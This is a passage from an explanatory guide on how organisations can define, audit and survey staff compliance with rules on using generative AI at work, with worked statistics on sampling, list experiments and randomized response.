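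To look for the first form, a manager can ask when anyone last checked whether staff follow the policy, and what changed afterwards. To look for the second, the manager can check whether letters with the tick contain fewer mistakes than those without it.

### What public sector workers report

These theories are older than generative AI, and there is still little evidence for applying them to it. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, November 2026) is the largest recent source. It reports a March 2025 survey of 3,362 public sector workers in the UK, the US, South Africa and seven EU countries. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and asked the questions in English in every country.

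| Region | Respondents | Had used generative AI at work | Said their organization had adopted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 999 | 55% | 36% |
| EU | 568 | 65% | 19% |
| US | 950 | 70% | 32% |
| South Africa | 845 | 84% | just over 50% |

In the EU, 65% of respondents had used generative AI, but only 19% said their organization had adopted AI, so at least 46% had used it without reporting adoption. This fits the idea that people use AI before their organizations formally decide to adopt it, but like the Melbourne survey's figure for free public tools, it isn't a rate of violations.

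The sample also probably overstates use. People who take online surveys for money are likely to be comfortable with technology, and 41% of the EU respondents were under 30. The researchers did not weight the results to match each country's public workforce.

Frontline staff were more likely than others to have used generative AI (71% against 64%). Esnaashari and colleagues discuss this as a surprise, but their results describe the difference as not significant. A raw gap of seven points would be unlikely to arise by chance in a sample this large, so they probably adjusted for factors such as country and profession. South African respondents, for instance, used AI the most and were also the most likely to work on the front line. A safer conclusion is that frontline staff use AI at least as much as their colleagues.

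They were also less aware of AI guidelines, which in this survey meant named national and international documents such as the EU AI Act, not an employer's own policy. The British government published its Generative AI Framework in January 2024. Fourteen months later, 8% of the UK respondents said they had heard of it. The true share may be lower, because 9% of the American respondents said the same, and few of them had any reason to know a British framework. Nearly half of the UK sample worked in local government, where a document written mainly for civil servants may never have come up. The framework doesn't seem to have reached most of these workers after it was published.

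Supervisors used generative AI more than the people they supervised (77% against 62%) and knew the guidelines better. Esnaashari and colleagues recommend having supervisors pass on guidance, along with training and instructions attached to the tools. That is sensible, but supervisors who use AI heavily may also pass on their own habits, and the survey can't show whether staff learn those habits or the official rule.

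The survey partly supports Lipsky's account of workload. About 80% of generative AI users said it made them more productive, but around 30% said it had increased what was expected of them, rising to more than half in South Africa. If managers fill the time AI saves with more cases, staff will have no extra time to check its output. Staff used AI mostly for emails, documents and reports, and least for working directly with the public. In 1980 Lipsky doubted that society was ready to let machines make decisions about people, and these workers mostly don't describe doing so. But an AI-written report can still influence a decision if the official making the decision reads nothing else.

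### Staff who write their own rules

Surveys provide little evidence of what people do when there is no official rule. Bárcena Juárez and Cardona-Gómez (2026), in *Governing Before Rules*, studied advisers at the Mexico City Congress, who prepare bills, speeches and committee papers for legislators. The congress appeared to have no formal AI rules. One interviewee called AI use "a personal matter of each deputy, technician, or advisor".

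Of 42 staff who answered a questionnaire, 21 used AI for work, and 16 of those used ChatGPT. None of the 21 had learned to use AI from official training. Among all 42 staff, 57% received urgent requests at least three or four times a week, the kind of pressure Lipsky describes.

The researchers also held a workshop where about 50 people, including some legislators, worked in teams to sort possible uses of AI into acceptable, doubtful and unacceptable. The teams accepted AI for summarising, comparing documents and preparing rough drafts. They rejected it for writing final legal text or making legal arguments without human review. In the questionnaire, 93% had rated mandatory human supervision of the final output as important or very important.

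So people with no rule to follow still arrived at a fairly consistent one, which protected authorship and accuracy better than confidentiality. The most common worry was invented or false information, chosen by 60%, while 38% chose leaks of sensitive information. Yet even an acceptable use, such as summarising a confidential committee opinion, can mean uploading the document to a company's servers. Bárcena Juárez and Cardona-Gómez warn that the informal limits are fragile, because staff leave and repeated shortcuts come to seem normal.

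The study is small, and its design partly explains the agreement. The researchers estimate that the congress has roughly 180 advisers. The 42 respondents came through networks connected with the workshop, so people interested in AI were more likely to take part. The researchers had also explained the difference between helpful, conditional and prohibited uses before the teams began sorting. The advisers serve legislators, not the public, so they are only loosely comparable to Lipsky's welfare workers.

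Jonathan, Kuika Watat and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Governance-Practice Gap*, interviewed sixteen people at different levels of one Kenyan public organization. They found that staff had started using generative AI on their own initiative, that shadow AI was widespread, and that formal controls came later. Managers responded gradually, with closer human oversight and informal advice, while people stayed accountable for the results. The study shows that a policy can develop this way, but sixteen interviews in one organization can't establish how common the pattern is.

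Public servants elsewhere have also bypassed restrictions without rejecting them. *How public servants use Generative AI in their work* (2026), a summary from the Australia and New Zealand School of Government (ANZSOG), describes 37 interviews with Australian public servants. Some used AI in ways their employers hadn't approved, while calling for caution in introducing it. Mikalef and colleagues studied eight European administrations that were actively introducing AI, and staff there still switched between official and outside tools depending on the task and on convenience. One interviewee described the official tool as "basically a ChatGPT clone". Staff can easily forget that the rules for two tools differ when the tools look and behave alike.

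### When the worker is right and the rule is wrong

Some researchers reject the assumption, made so far in this discussion, that any change to the rule on its way down is a loss. Najam (1995), in *Learning from the Literature on Policy Implementation*, describes how early writers on administration treated implementation as automatic, with leaders deciding and subordinates carrying out the decision. Later, "top-down" researchers, who start from the policymakers' goals, argued with "bottom-up" researchers, who start from the people doing the work.

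In 1979, Richard Elmore, one of the best-known writers on bottom-up policy implementation, proposed working backwards. A policymaker begins with the specific behaviour that causes the problem and asks what each level of the organization could do about it. The goal is to reduce the problem rather than to achieve full compliance with the original instructions.

Hupe, Nangia and Hill (2014), in *Studying implementation beyond deficit analysis*, used the UK's policy on inclusion in education to show that policy goals are seldom self-explanatory, and that the people involved keep shaping a policy while they carry it out. Hupe and Hill (2016), in *And the rest is implementation*, add that the top-down view neglects ambiguity and conflict, so it only partly explains disappointing results. Chang and Brewer (2022), who reviewed research on street-level bureaucracy since Lipsky's book, note that studies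 often depict frontline workers as well-meaning people who make quick decisions when they face dilemmas.

Suppose an agency bans AI for all letters to the public because it fears factual errors. A caseworker uses a chatbot to simplify a standard explanation of the appeals process for a claimant with a learning disability. The caseworker enters no personal details and checks every sentence. This violates the rule but may well serve the claimant better than the standard text. If the agency counted this letter alongside an unchecked one and punished both, it would learn nothing about its rule. If many caseworkers use AI this way, the agency probably needs an exception for simplifying standard text.

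Discretion also has dangers. Lipsky warned that frontline workers can fall back on favouritism and stereotypes, and a caseworker could do the same when deciding which claimants deserve a carefully checked letter. Najam cites Theodore Lowi, who argued in 1969 that leaving too much to the people who carry out policy undermines democratic accountability, because caseworkers, unlike elected officials, don't answer to voters.

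Local judgement is a weaker justification for breaking limits on data than for departing from rules about style or format. A worker who simplifies a letter can usually see whether it helped the recipient, but one who pastes a client's medical history into a public chatbot can't see what happens to the data, and the client, who bears the risk, doesn't know about it. For either kind of rule, a manager needs to ask what the rule was meant to prevent and whether the worker's alternative prevents it before deciding whether to correct the worker or rewrite the rule.

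## Decide what counts as a violation and how many cases to check

A manager can't tell a justified exception from a violation if the rule is "use AI responsibly". A caseworker who pastes a client's medical history into a public chatbot and then carefully checks the answer could honestly claim to have followed that rule. Two auditors might disagree about the same case, so the violation rate would depend on which of them counted.

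### Turn a vague sentence into a rule

A checkable rule specifies who must follow it, which tools and which data or tasks it covers, what evidence would reveal a violation, and what the threshold for a violation is.

Suppose an agency has 20,000 staff who handle benefit claims, and its IT department has assessed and approved one chatbot. The agency replaces "use AI responsibly" with two rules: client records may go only into the approved chatbot, and staff must declare letters that AI drafted. Both rules still need more detail.

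| Question | Client records | AI-drafted letters |
|---|---|---|
| Who? | Everyone with access to client files, including contractors | Whoever sends the letter |
| Which tool? | Any AI tool except the approved assistant, on any device | Any AI tool, including the approved assistant |
| Which data or task? | Anything from a client's file, even with the name removed | Letters to clients |
| What evidence? | Logs, which are machine records of activity such as websites contacted | The declaration, compared with the letter and its drafts |
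| How much counts? | Any amount | One AI-written sentence that the sender kept |

The one-sentence threshold is arbitrary. A caseworker who keeps a single sentence from a chatbot has to declare it, while one who only took the chatbot's advice on how to organize the letter doesn't. The agency may change the threshold later, but until then, two auditors who read the same drafts should at least reach the same count.

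### A precise rule for reviewing papers

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) wrote an unusually precise AI rule, in two versions, for its 2026 paper reviewers. Policy A banned reviewers from using large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, at any stage. Policy B allowed LLMs for some purposes, and ICML listed examples.

| Allowed under Policy B | Not allowed under Policy B |
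|---|---|
| Putting the paper into a "privacy-compliant" LLM | Putting the paper into any other LLM |
| Asking clarifying questions about the paper or its background | Asking for a summary of the paper |
| Finding related work and overlaps with it | Asking about the paper's strengths and weaknesses |
| Polishing the finished review | Asking for a review, or for questions to put to the paper's authors |

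ICML told each reviewer to follow a single policy for all their papers and displayed it on the reviewer console, so nobody had to search for it. Any attempt to deviate from the assigned policy counted as a violation. ICML defined a privacy-compliant tool as one that doesn't train on logged data and limits how long it keeps data, while admitting that this was an oversimplification. In its sample workflow for Policy B, the reviewer reads the paper with an LLM's help, writes a summary and a judgement without the LLM, and uses it again only to polish the text.

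*Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) explains the organizers' choices. They surveyed past reviewers and allowed polishing because about 70% said they were likely to use an LLM for it and about 40% said a ban on help with writing would hamper them. They did not allow summaries, the next most common use after those they allowed, because they wanted reviewers to assess papers themselves. The percentages are rough, as only 150 of 1,100 people answered one survey and 74 of 500 answered the other.

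Examples reduce disputes about what counts as a violation but don't end them. If a policy allows clarifying questions but bans summaries, people can still disagree about "What does section 3 prove?", because a good answer would summarize section 3.

### Grammar checkers, built-in AI and other people's summaries

Policy A exempted "inadvertent" LLM use in tools not traditionally based on LLMs, such as web search and grammar checkers. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) set a much broader rule for its 2026 meeting. Authors and reviewers had to disclose any use of an LLM, with examples ranging from improving grammar to drafting whole sections.

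ICLR's rule is simpler to state, but an author may not know that a word processor corrects grammar with an LLM. If most people use such software and declare it, readers also learn very little from a declaration. ICML's exception avoids both problems, but whether a use was inadvertent depends on what the reviewer knew, which is hard to check. The agency's one-sentence threshold doesn't depend on intent. Clicking a button that rewrites a sentence counts, whichever program the button is in, but correcting a spelling mistake doesn't.

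Search engines now put AI-written answers above their results, so a caseworker who looks up a benefit rule may read AI text without asking for it. Reading it breaks neither of the agency's rules. Typing a client's name and diagnosis into the search box might break the first one, depending on how the search engine works, which the caseworker can't be expected to know. A better rule would forbid putting client records into any outside service, with or without AI. For office software, the agency needs to keep a current, dated list of the built-in AI features that count as part of the approved assistant.

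Summaries made by a colleague's AI tool are harder to classify. If a caseworker receives a case summary that a colleague produced with a personal chatbot, the colleague has broken the client records rule and the caseworker hasn't, so an auditor should count one violation. If the caseworker copies two sentences of the summary into a letter, AI wrote part of that letter, but the caseworker may not know it. The agency could require staff to label the AI summaries they make, so that caseworkers know what to declare and auditors have something to check.

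Before it publishes the rules, the agency can find other hard cases by giving ten caseworkers the same twenty examples and asking which are violations. If they disagree on an example, the wording needs more work.

### Sort rules by the evidence they leave

| Where the evidence is | Examples | What the agency can report |
|---|---|---|
| In records | Public chatbots opened on office computers; training completed | A compliance rate for the activity the records cover |
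| Only in the work itself | Undeclared AI drafting; invented sources; mistakes that a proper check would have caught | An estimate, which depends on how well the auditors spot violations |
| Nowhere | Asking a chatbot on a personal phone whether to refuse a claim, then writing the refusal unaided | Nothing |

The compliance rate is the share of acts covered by a rule that obey it. It needs a stated scope, because the evidence available for the same rule can differ by setting. If a caseworker sends a client's record to a public chatbot from an office computer, the logs may show it, but if they use a personal phone, there may be no evidence that the agency could ever see.

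Agarwal and colleagues accepted that parts of Policy B, including the requirement to use privacy-compliant tools, were "not realistically enforceable". They relied on reviewers' honesty, as they always had for keeping papers confidential. They also recognized that allowing one use of AI can hide another. Once reviewers may polish their text with an LLM, some AI-writing detectors can no longer identify violations, because a permitted review may contain AI wording too. Invented content in a review was still a clear violation, however the reviewer had produced it.

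An organization can therefore make some rules checkable by writing them as requirements for the result. An auditor can test any letter against the rule "every regulation cited in a letter must exist and apply to the case", but has little to examine if the rule is "check AI output carefully". The organization can also have staff create evidence. ICML's sample workflow has reviewers write their judgement outside the LLM, and an agency could ask caseworkers to save a similar note before they consult the assistant. Each note takes time, though, and uses some of the staff's compliance budget.

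Some rules will remain impossible to check. An organization may still want them as statements of what it expects, but it shouldn't publish a compliance rate for them.

### Count people, tasks or records

In one month, the agency's staff carry out 800,000 tasks that involve a client's record, an average of 40 per person. In 8,000 of those tasks, someone puts the record into a tool other than the approved assistant, and 4,000 different people do this. The agency's managers don't know these true figures and will have to estimate them.

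Of the 20,000 staff, 4,000 (20%) broke the rule. They broke it in 8,000 of 800,000 tasks (1%), so the compliance rate for the month, measured by task, is 99%.

The director needs both figures. A director who hears only the first will probably conclude that the rule has failed. The agency can't sensibly discipline 4,000 people, so the director might order training for everyone or replace the approved assistant. The second figure alone might lead the director to leave things as they are. If the people who broke the rule had average workloads, they broke it in only two of their 40 tasks. Most of them can evidently work within the rule, so the agency should find out what was different about those two tasks.

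Clients have more reason to care about the 8,000 violations than about either percentage, because each violation may have given an outside company someone's medical or financial details. The 792,000 compliant tasks don't undo those disclosures.

An average can also hide very different patterns. If 4,000 people broke the rule 8,000 times in total, each person may have broken it twice, or 3,900 may have broken it once and 100 may have broken it 41 times each. In the second case, managers could deal with about half the violations by talking to 100 people.

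The share of staff who have broken the rule also depends on the period measured. If 20% break it each month, and past violators are no more or less likely than anyone else to break it again, 93% of staff will have broken it at least once within a year (1 − 0.8¹²). If the same people break it every month, the figure stays at 20%. The rate per task could be 1% in both cases. Asking "Have you ever broken the policy?" is therefore a poor way to track change, because the share answering yes cannot fall unless people forget, lie or leave.

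Managers also have to decide which tasks belong in the denominator. Many of the 800,000 may not involve AI. If staff used AI in 100,000 of them, the violation rate among those would be 8%. For the letters rule, the right denominator is the number of AI-drafted letters, which the agency doesn't know because some people haven't declared theirs. A rise in declarations could mean that staff have become more honest or are using AI more.

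ICML's results show how easily these counts get mixed up. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organizers detected 795 reviews that broke Policy A, written by 506 people. That is about 1% of all reviews, including those under Policy B, which allowed some LLM use. If half of all reviews fell under Policy A, the rate there would be about 2%, and higher if some violations escaped detection. As a penalty, the conference rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions. The first version of the announcement linked those papers to all 506 reviewers, but the organizers later corrected this to 398 because the other 108 had no active submission for which they were the designated reviewer.

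### How many tasks to check

The agency can't examine all 800,000 tasks, so it draws a random sample. If auditors check 59 tasks and find no violations, they can say with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 5%.

Suppose the true rate is exactly 5%. Each random task then has a 0.95 chance of being clean, and the chance that all 59 are clean is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. If the true rate were higher, 59 clean tasks would be even less likely. So if all 59 are clean, either the rate is below 5% or the auditors got a result that had less than a one-in-twenty chance of occurring. With 58 tasks the chance is 5.1%, just above the 5% cutoff, so the auditors need 59.

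Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 clean tasks, because if the rate were 1%, the chance of finding no violations in 299 tasks would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 4.95%. Dividing 3 by the rate gives approximately the number of tasks needed, which is 60 for a 5% rate and 300 for a 1% rate. The size of the agency hardly matters, so a department with 10,000 tasks a month needs almost as many checks as the whole agency with its 800,000.

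At the agency's true violation rate of 1%, an audit of 59 tasks would find no violations 55% of the time (0.99⁵⁹). The auditors could then correctly report a rate below 5%, but a director who concluded that there were no violations would overlook 8,000. An audit of 299 tasks would find about three violations on average.

If auditors find even one violation in 59 tasks, they can only say that the rate is below about 7.8%. To allow for one violation and still show a rate below 5%, they need to check 93 tasks, and they have to choose that number beforehand. Auditors who keep adding tasks until the result looks good will overstate their confidence.

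The arithmetic also assumes that the auditors choose each task separately. It would be more convenient to read all 320 tasks that eight employees did that month, but 80% of staff broke no rule that month, so there is a 17% chance (0.8⁸) that none of the eight did. With 320 separately chosen tasks, the chance of finding no violations would be 4%.

Auditors also miss some violations. If they recognize only half of the violations they examine (a sensitivity of 50%), 299 apparently clean tasks show only that the rate is below 2%. If a violation leaves no evidence, auditors cannot detect it however many tasks they check.

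Measuring improvement takes far more work than ruling out a high rate. Suppose the agency improves the approved assistant and hopes to halve violations from 1% of tasks to 0.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that change by the usual statistical standard, it would need to check roughly 4,700 tasks before and 4,700 after. An agency that can't check that many could use evidence that takes less work to collect, such as logs. It could also concentrate its checks on the tasks where it expects most violations, but those results would describe only those tasks.

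### When the count becomes a target

Once managers have a violation rate, they will be tempted to use it in performance reviews. Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, cites Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...". The clearest recent examples of this come from companies that wanted their staff to use more AI.

People may game a measure even when it carries no official reward. Amazon set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week, and an internal leaderboard called Kirorank scored staff on their use of the company's AI coding platform. Some employees ran AI agents on pointless tasks to climb the leaderboard. This is called "tokenmaxxing", after tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. Amazon had told employees that token counts would not affect their performance reviews, according to Roytburg, but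 several feared that managers were watching anyway. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, describes the same practice at Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce.

Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* that Amazon dropped the leaderboard in May 2026. In October, the company published a memo to its engineers that called token counts and similar metrics "deeply flawed", but it did not abandon them. Tilo (2026) reports in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* that Amazon's leaders still find the metrics correlate well with results. They advise managers to look into the heaviest and lightest users instead of rewarding total use.

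News reports can't show how much of the recorded use is fake, but Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) could estimate it in *When Less Is More* because they had the text of every question that staff at a large Chinese medical-device company asked its internal AI assistant. Only 14.8% of employees tried the assistant in its first month. The company then required about 5,000 people to submit at least 200 queries a month, with a warning for a first failure and a fine for repeated ones.

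The rule brought in many new users, but after three months about 41% of the staff it covered had still never submitted a query. Among those who used the assistant in a given month, 12% submitted exactly 200 queries and 95% submitted at most 220. Use rose sharply in the last days of each month. Gong and colleagues classed 31% of the queries as repeated or unrelated to work. They counted a query as repeated only if it exactly matched an earlier one by the same person that month, so they didn't count repeats in which the person had changed a word.

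In July 2025 headquarters halved the target in a memo that some branches took as a guideline, so 19 branches switched at once while 15 were still enforcing the old target in December. The researchers could therefore compare branches under the two targets. The lower target cut usage by about 29 queries per person per month, 26 of them repeated or off-task, and useful queries hardly changed. Monthly sales per salesperson rose by 7%, but the researchers had sales figures from only eight branches and couldn't tell whether the gain came from saved time or better use of the assistant.

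A compliance target could go wrong in the same way. If the agency ranked departments by the violations in its logs, a department could improve its ranking by moving its chatbot use to personal phones, which would make clients no safer. If the agency rewarded declarations of AI use, staff could add a stock declaration to every letter, and nobody could tell which ones AI had drafted.

The agency would do better to use its count to find problems and keep it out of performance reviews. Auditors from outside a department should choose which tasks to check, and department heads shouldn't know the selection in advance. Managers can also look for the patterns that revealed gaming at the medical-device company, such as results that barely meet a threshold or a rush of activity before a deadline. A department that reports a violation rate just under the permitted limit every month deserves closer scrutiny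 than one whose rate varies.

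## Ask people about their AI use

Asking staff whether they break an AI rule costs less than auditing their work, and it can uncover chatbot use on personal phones that an audit would miss. But published surveys of unapproved AI use differ so widely that they could support almost any view of the problem.

### Why company surveys disagree

Four technology and information companies paid for surveys between October 2025 and April 2026. Microsoft's *Rise in ‘Shadow AI’ tools raising security concerns for UK organisations* reported the highest figure, 71%. PagerDuty, which sells software for running IT operations, reported the next highest in *66% of Office Professionals Have Used AI Tools or Services at Work* (2026). BlackFog (2026), which sells protection against data theft, reported 49%. Thomson Reuters, which sells AI tools to lawyers and accountants, reported the lowest, 34%, in its *Future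 of Professionals Report 2026* (2026).

| Survey | Result | What people reported | Whom the percentage covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 71% | Having used unapproved consumer AI tools at work | 2,003 UK employees |
| PagerDuty | 66% | Having used AI at work although they believed company policy did not allow it | People who had used AI for work, from a sample of 1,250 office professionals in four countries |
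| BlackFog | 49% | Using AI tools their employer had not sanctioned | 2,000 UK and US employees at companies with more than 500 staff |
| Thomson Reuters | 34% | Using AI tools their organization hasn't sanctioned, in ways it can't see | 1,816 professionals in law, tax, audit and related fields in 62 countries |

Only PagerDuty's question is about knowingly breaking a rule. Microsoft's question covers any consumer tool that the employer hasn't approved, and 28% of employees told Microsoft that their company provided no approved option. So some of the 71% may not have broken any rule.

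PagerDuty's figure is not much lower than Microsoft's, even though its question is stricter. For the UK, PagerDuty's *63% of UK Office Professionals Have Used AI Tools or Services* (2026) reports a figure only eight points below Microsoft's 71%. One reason is that PagerDuty surveyed only companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million, where 86% of respondents believed there was an AI policy to break. Another is that PagerDuty's 66%, like the Melbourne survey's 44%, is a share only of people who have used AI for work. That is easy to miss because Janke (2026), in *Shadow AI Is Happening Within Your Organization*, a post on PagerDuty's blog, gives the 66% once as a share of office professionals and once as a share of workers who have used AI.

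The surveys also cover different periods. In Microsoft's, 71% of respondents had used an unapproved tool at some point, and 51% used one every week. Thomson Reuters asked about current use, so its 34% is better compared with the 51%.

The rest of that gap probably exists because the companies surveyed different groups of people. Thomson Reuters surveyed people in professions with strict duties of confidentiality. *Shadow AI in government* (Butler, 2026) reports even less unsanctioned use among government professionals, about 27%. Managers seem to report more. *Lurking in the shadows*, in the Journal of Accountancy, cites a survey of over 1,000 US employees by the news site Cybernews, in which 59% of respondents used unapproved tools, compared with 93% of executives and senior managers. Some surveys also screen out people who are unlikely to use AI. IBM's *Is rising AI adoption across the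 US workforce creating shadow AI risks?* is based on office workers who were already familiar with AI tools.

All four companies sell something that a worried manager might buy, so each gains from a high figure. That may influence which number a company puts in its headline (Microsoft could have led with 51%), but it can't explain why one company got 71% and another 34%.

Some of the answers are also hard to believe. Among the PagerDuty respondents who had used AI against policy, 48% reported formal consequences, such as a warning or disciplinary action. That is nearly a third of all respondents who had used AI for work (0.66 × 0.48), a very high rate of discipline for something so common. Perhaps respondents counted automatic warnings on their screens, or ticked boxes without much thought. PagerDuty's stated margin of error, 2.8 points for the full sample, covers only chance differences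 in who was sampled, not careless answers or a loosely worded question.

The agency with 20,000 staff can use the 27% figure for government only as a rough guide, because it covers other people working under other rules. To learn whether its own staff follow its client records rule, the agency has to ask them.

### A direct question

In an anonymous online form, the agency asks 500 randomly chosen staff, "In the past month, have you put anything from a client's file into an AI tool other than the approved assistant?" The question covers one act and one period and uses the rule's own wording, so a "yes" means a violation. Sixty people (12%) say yes.

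The margin of error for a percentage p from n people is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Here that is 1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88/500), or about 2.8 points, so the agency could report a range of roughly 9% to 15%.

The true figure for the month is 20%, outside that range. A random sample of 500 staff would include about 100 who broke the rule, so if nobody confessed falsely, about 40 of them denied it. Asking more people wouldn't help, because if all 20,000 staff answered in the same way, the agency would still get 12%, even with no sampling error.

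Denial on this scale is common. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies that compared people's answers with records of what they had done. In one study, 85% of Ugandan businesses that had evaded tax denied it. False confessions were rare, so direct questions about disapproved behaviour usually underestimate it. The size of the error depends on the topic. For example, Norwegians' accounts of whether they had voted matched the official register 96% of the time.

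Bursztyn and colleagues distinguish three reasons people may hide the truth: they fear punishment, they fear what others will think, or they don't want to admit something to themselves. An agency caseworker might have all three, since the employer is the one asking.

Anonymity helps with the first two, if people believe in it. In *Assessing the Prevalence of AI-assisted Cheating in Programming Courses* (2025), a pilot study, students readily admitted in an anonymous survey to cheating with AI, but only one of the 15 then invited to an interview accepted. An online form is therefore better than a conversation with a manager, though dwelling on its privacy guarantees can make people suspicious. Some survey designers begin with a reassuring sentence, such as "People differ in how closely they follow this rule." Bursztyn and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether this works.

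### Questions about colleagues

People who won't admit to something may still be willing to say that others do it. Yier Ling, Alex Kale and Alex Imas asked 338 University of Chicago undergraduates about their own AI use and the average student's for *Underreporting of AI use*, which they presented at a conference in April 2026. About 60% said they used AI, while 90% said the average student did, according to The Hechinger Report.

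The researchers then showed these results to 98 other undergraduates and asked them to explain the gap. Most explanations involved shame and the fear of seeming incompetent, according to the University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use?*. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), Imas concludes that the true figure is much closer to 90% than to 60%, but acknowledges that the researchers had no record of students' actual use.

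The evidence for that conclusion is weak. If 60% of students use AI, then the typical student uses it, and even the 40% who don't could truthfully say so. The answers about frequency avoid this problem. Students typically said that others used AI four or five days a week, while the most common answer about themselves was zero or one. But they may have overestimated their peers' use, since a student with a chatbot open is easier to notice than one working without it. The Hechinger Report points out that students often overestimate how much their peers drink. The 98 students who offered explanations for the gap had no better information than the first group.

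Imas also notes that the bias can be in the opposite direction. People may exaggerate their AI use in a workplace that encourages it, as some Amazon staff did by giving agents pointless tasks.

The agency could ask, "Of the ten colleagues you work with most closely, how many have done this in the past month?" This avoids the confusion about the typical person, but staff may not know the answer, so the question is more useful for finding out what they believe is normal. If a team thinks everyone breaks the rule but few people do, telling them how few do might help.

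### A list experiment

A list experiment hides each person's answer inside a count. The agency picks 2,000 staff at random and divides them, also at random, into two groups of 1,000. The first group sees three harmless statements about the past month:

- I worked from home on at least half of my working days.
- I attended a training session.
- I spoke to a client about an appeal.

The second group sees the same three statements and a fourth: "I put something from a client's file into an AI tool other than the approved assistant." Everyone reports only how many of the statements are true, so an answer of "two" doesn't reveal whether the fourth is one of them.

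The first group's average count is 1.40 and the second group's is 1.62. Because the split was random, the harmless statements should add about the same amount to both averages, so the difference comes from the fourth statement:

prevalence = 1.62 − 1.40 = 0.22, or 22%

This estimate is close to the true 20%, but its margin of error is wide. If respondents' counts have a standard deviation (a measure of how much they vary) of 0.85 in both groups, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.85²/1,000 + 0.85²/1,000), or about 7.5 points. The agency can conclude only that between 14.5% and 29.5% of staff broke the rule. A direct question to the same 2,000 people would have a margin of under 2 points. A list would need about 17 times as many respondents to match that, which is more staff than the agency has.

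*Combining List Experiment and Direct Question Estimates of Sensitive Behavior Prevalence* (Aronow, Coppock and colleagues, 2014) names two assumptions the method depends on. "No Liars" means that people include the sensitive statement in their count if it is true of them, and "No Design Effects" means that its presence does not change how they count the others. Someone for whom all four statements are true may be tempted to lie, because answering "four" reveals that the sensitive one is true. Including harmless statements that are seldom true of the same person, such as working mostly at home and attending meetings in the office every day, makes this less likely. It also makes the counts vary less, which narrows the margin of error.

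Careless answers can distort the results of a list experiment more than lies do. The extra statement makes one group's list longer, so people in that group who guess pick higher numbers on average. In *Eliciting Information from Sensitive Survey Questions*, An and Liu (2020) show that if the true prevalence is d and a share c of people in both groups pick a number at random, the difference between the averages becomes d + c(1 − 2d)/2. If 10% of staff guessed, the agency would get 23% when the true rate was 20%, which is tolerable. When the true rate was 2%, it would get 6.8%, more than three times the true rate. A list experiment is therefore a bad way to measure rare behaviour.

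An and Liu also tested the assumptions on data from five published articles and found violations in most of the applications. Bursztyn and colleagues found only two studies that had checked list experiments against the truth about each respondent, one on tax evasion and one on voting. In both, the list was less accurate than a direct question, partly because respondents misunderstood the task or gave a plausible number without counting. Most other studies show that lists produce higher figures than direct questions, but those figures aren't necessarily more accurate.

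Aronow and colleagues suggest also asking everyone the direct question and using the list only to find hidden cases among those who say no. Suppose 12% of the agency's staff say yes, and among the other 88% the two groups' averages differ by 0.09. The estimate is 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.09, or about 20%. This narrows the margin of error only slightly, to about 7.1 points, but it also allows a check. Among people who admit the violation, the two averages should differ by exactly 1, because the fourth statement is true of all of them. If the difference is 0.6, people are miscounting or hiding something, and the agency shouldn't trust the result. The method assumes that nobody falsely admits the violation.

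### Randomized response

Randomized response, proposed by the statistician Stanley Warner in 1965, uses chance to conceal each person's true answer. In its version, the agency asks people whether they put client records into an unapproved AI tool in the past month. Each person privately rolls a die before answering. Those who roll a one answer "no" and those who roll a six answer "yes", regardless of the truth. Everyone else answers truthfully.

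The agency never sees the die, but it knows the odds. One-sixth of people have to say yes, and four-sixths answer truthfully, so:

share saying yes = 1/6 + 4/6 × prevalence

If 30% say yes, the prevalence is (0.30 − 0.167)/0.667, or 20%.

This method loses less precision than a list experiment. The forced answers carry no information, so the margin of error is 1.5 times that of an ordinary question when 30% say yes. With 2,000 staff, the margin is 3.0 percentage points, compared with 7.5 for the list experiment.

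The protection is incomplete, however. When the true rate is 20%, someone who says yes has a 56% chance of having broken the rule, compared with about 5% for someone who says no. A manager couldn't fairly discipline anyone on that evidence, but a caseworker might still reasonably be reluctant to answer yes. An innocent person who rolls a six has to say yes to something they didn't do, and some will refuse. If one in ten staff ignored the die and always said no, the share saying yes would fall to 27%, and the estimate to 15.5%. If enough people refused, the formula would give a negative number, as it has in some real studies.

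Bursztyn and colleagues cite a review of many studies in which randomized response raised reports of stigmatized behaviour by an average of 11 points. In the studies where the truth about each respondent was known, the results ranged from far too low to far too high. One explanation is that the elaborate procedure makes the question seem more dangerous. Bursztyn and colleagues also cite experiments by Elisabeth Coutts and Ben Jann in which over 79% of people said they fully understood the instructions but under 23% trusted the method to keep them anonymous.

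### What workers admitted and what their chat histories contained

In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) studied workers on Prolific using a direct question, a list experiment and records of what some of the workers had done. Researchers on Prolific usually pay for a person's own answers, so AI help can spoil a study.

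A July 2026 survey of 2,500 workers in the US, the UK and Canada included the sensitive statement "I have used ChatGPT or another AI tool to help complete a Prolific study." Of the 504 workers asked about it directly, 11.3% said yes. The other 1,996 did a double list experiment, in which they counted the true statements on each of two lists, one of which, chosen at random, included the sensitive statement. For each list, the workers who saw it without the sensitive statement were the comparison group for those who saw it with the statement. The resulting estimate was 14.2%, with a range of 9.7% to 18.7%. That is a margin of about 4.5 points, whereas the margin from a single list with the same number of people would be 7.5 points.

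The gap between 11.3% and 14.2% was not statistically significant, so the survey provides no clear evidence that workers hid AI use when asked directly, but it doesn't rule out hiding either. If the true share were 18%, more than a third of AI users would have denied it. The statement also covered any AI help, including help that a study allowed, so admitting it was less risky than admitting a violation to an employer.

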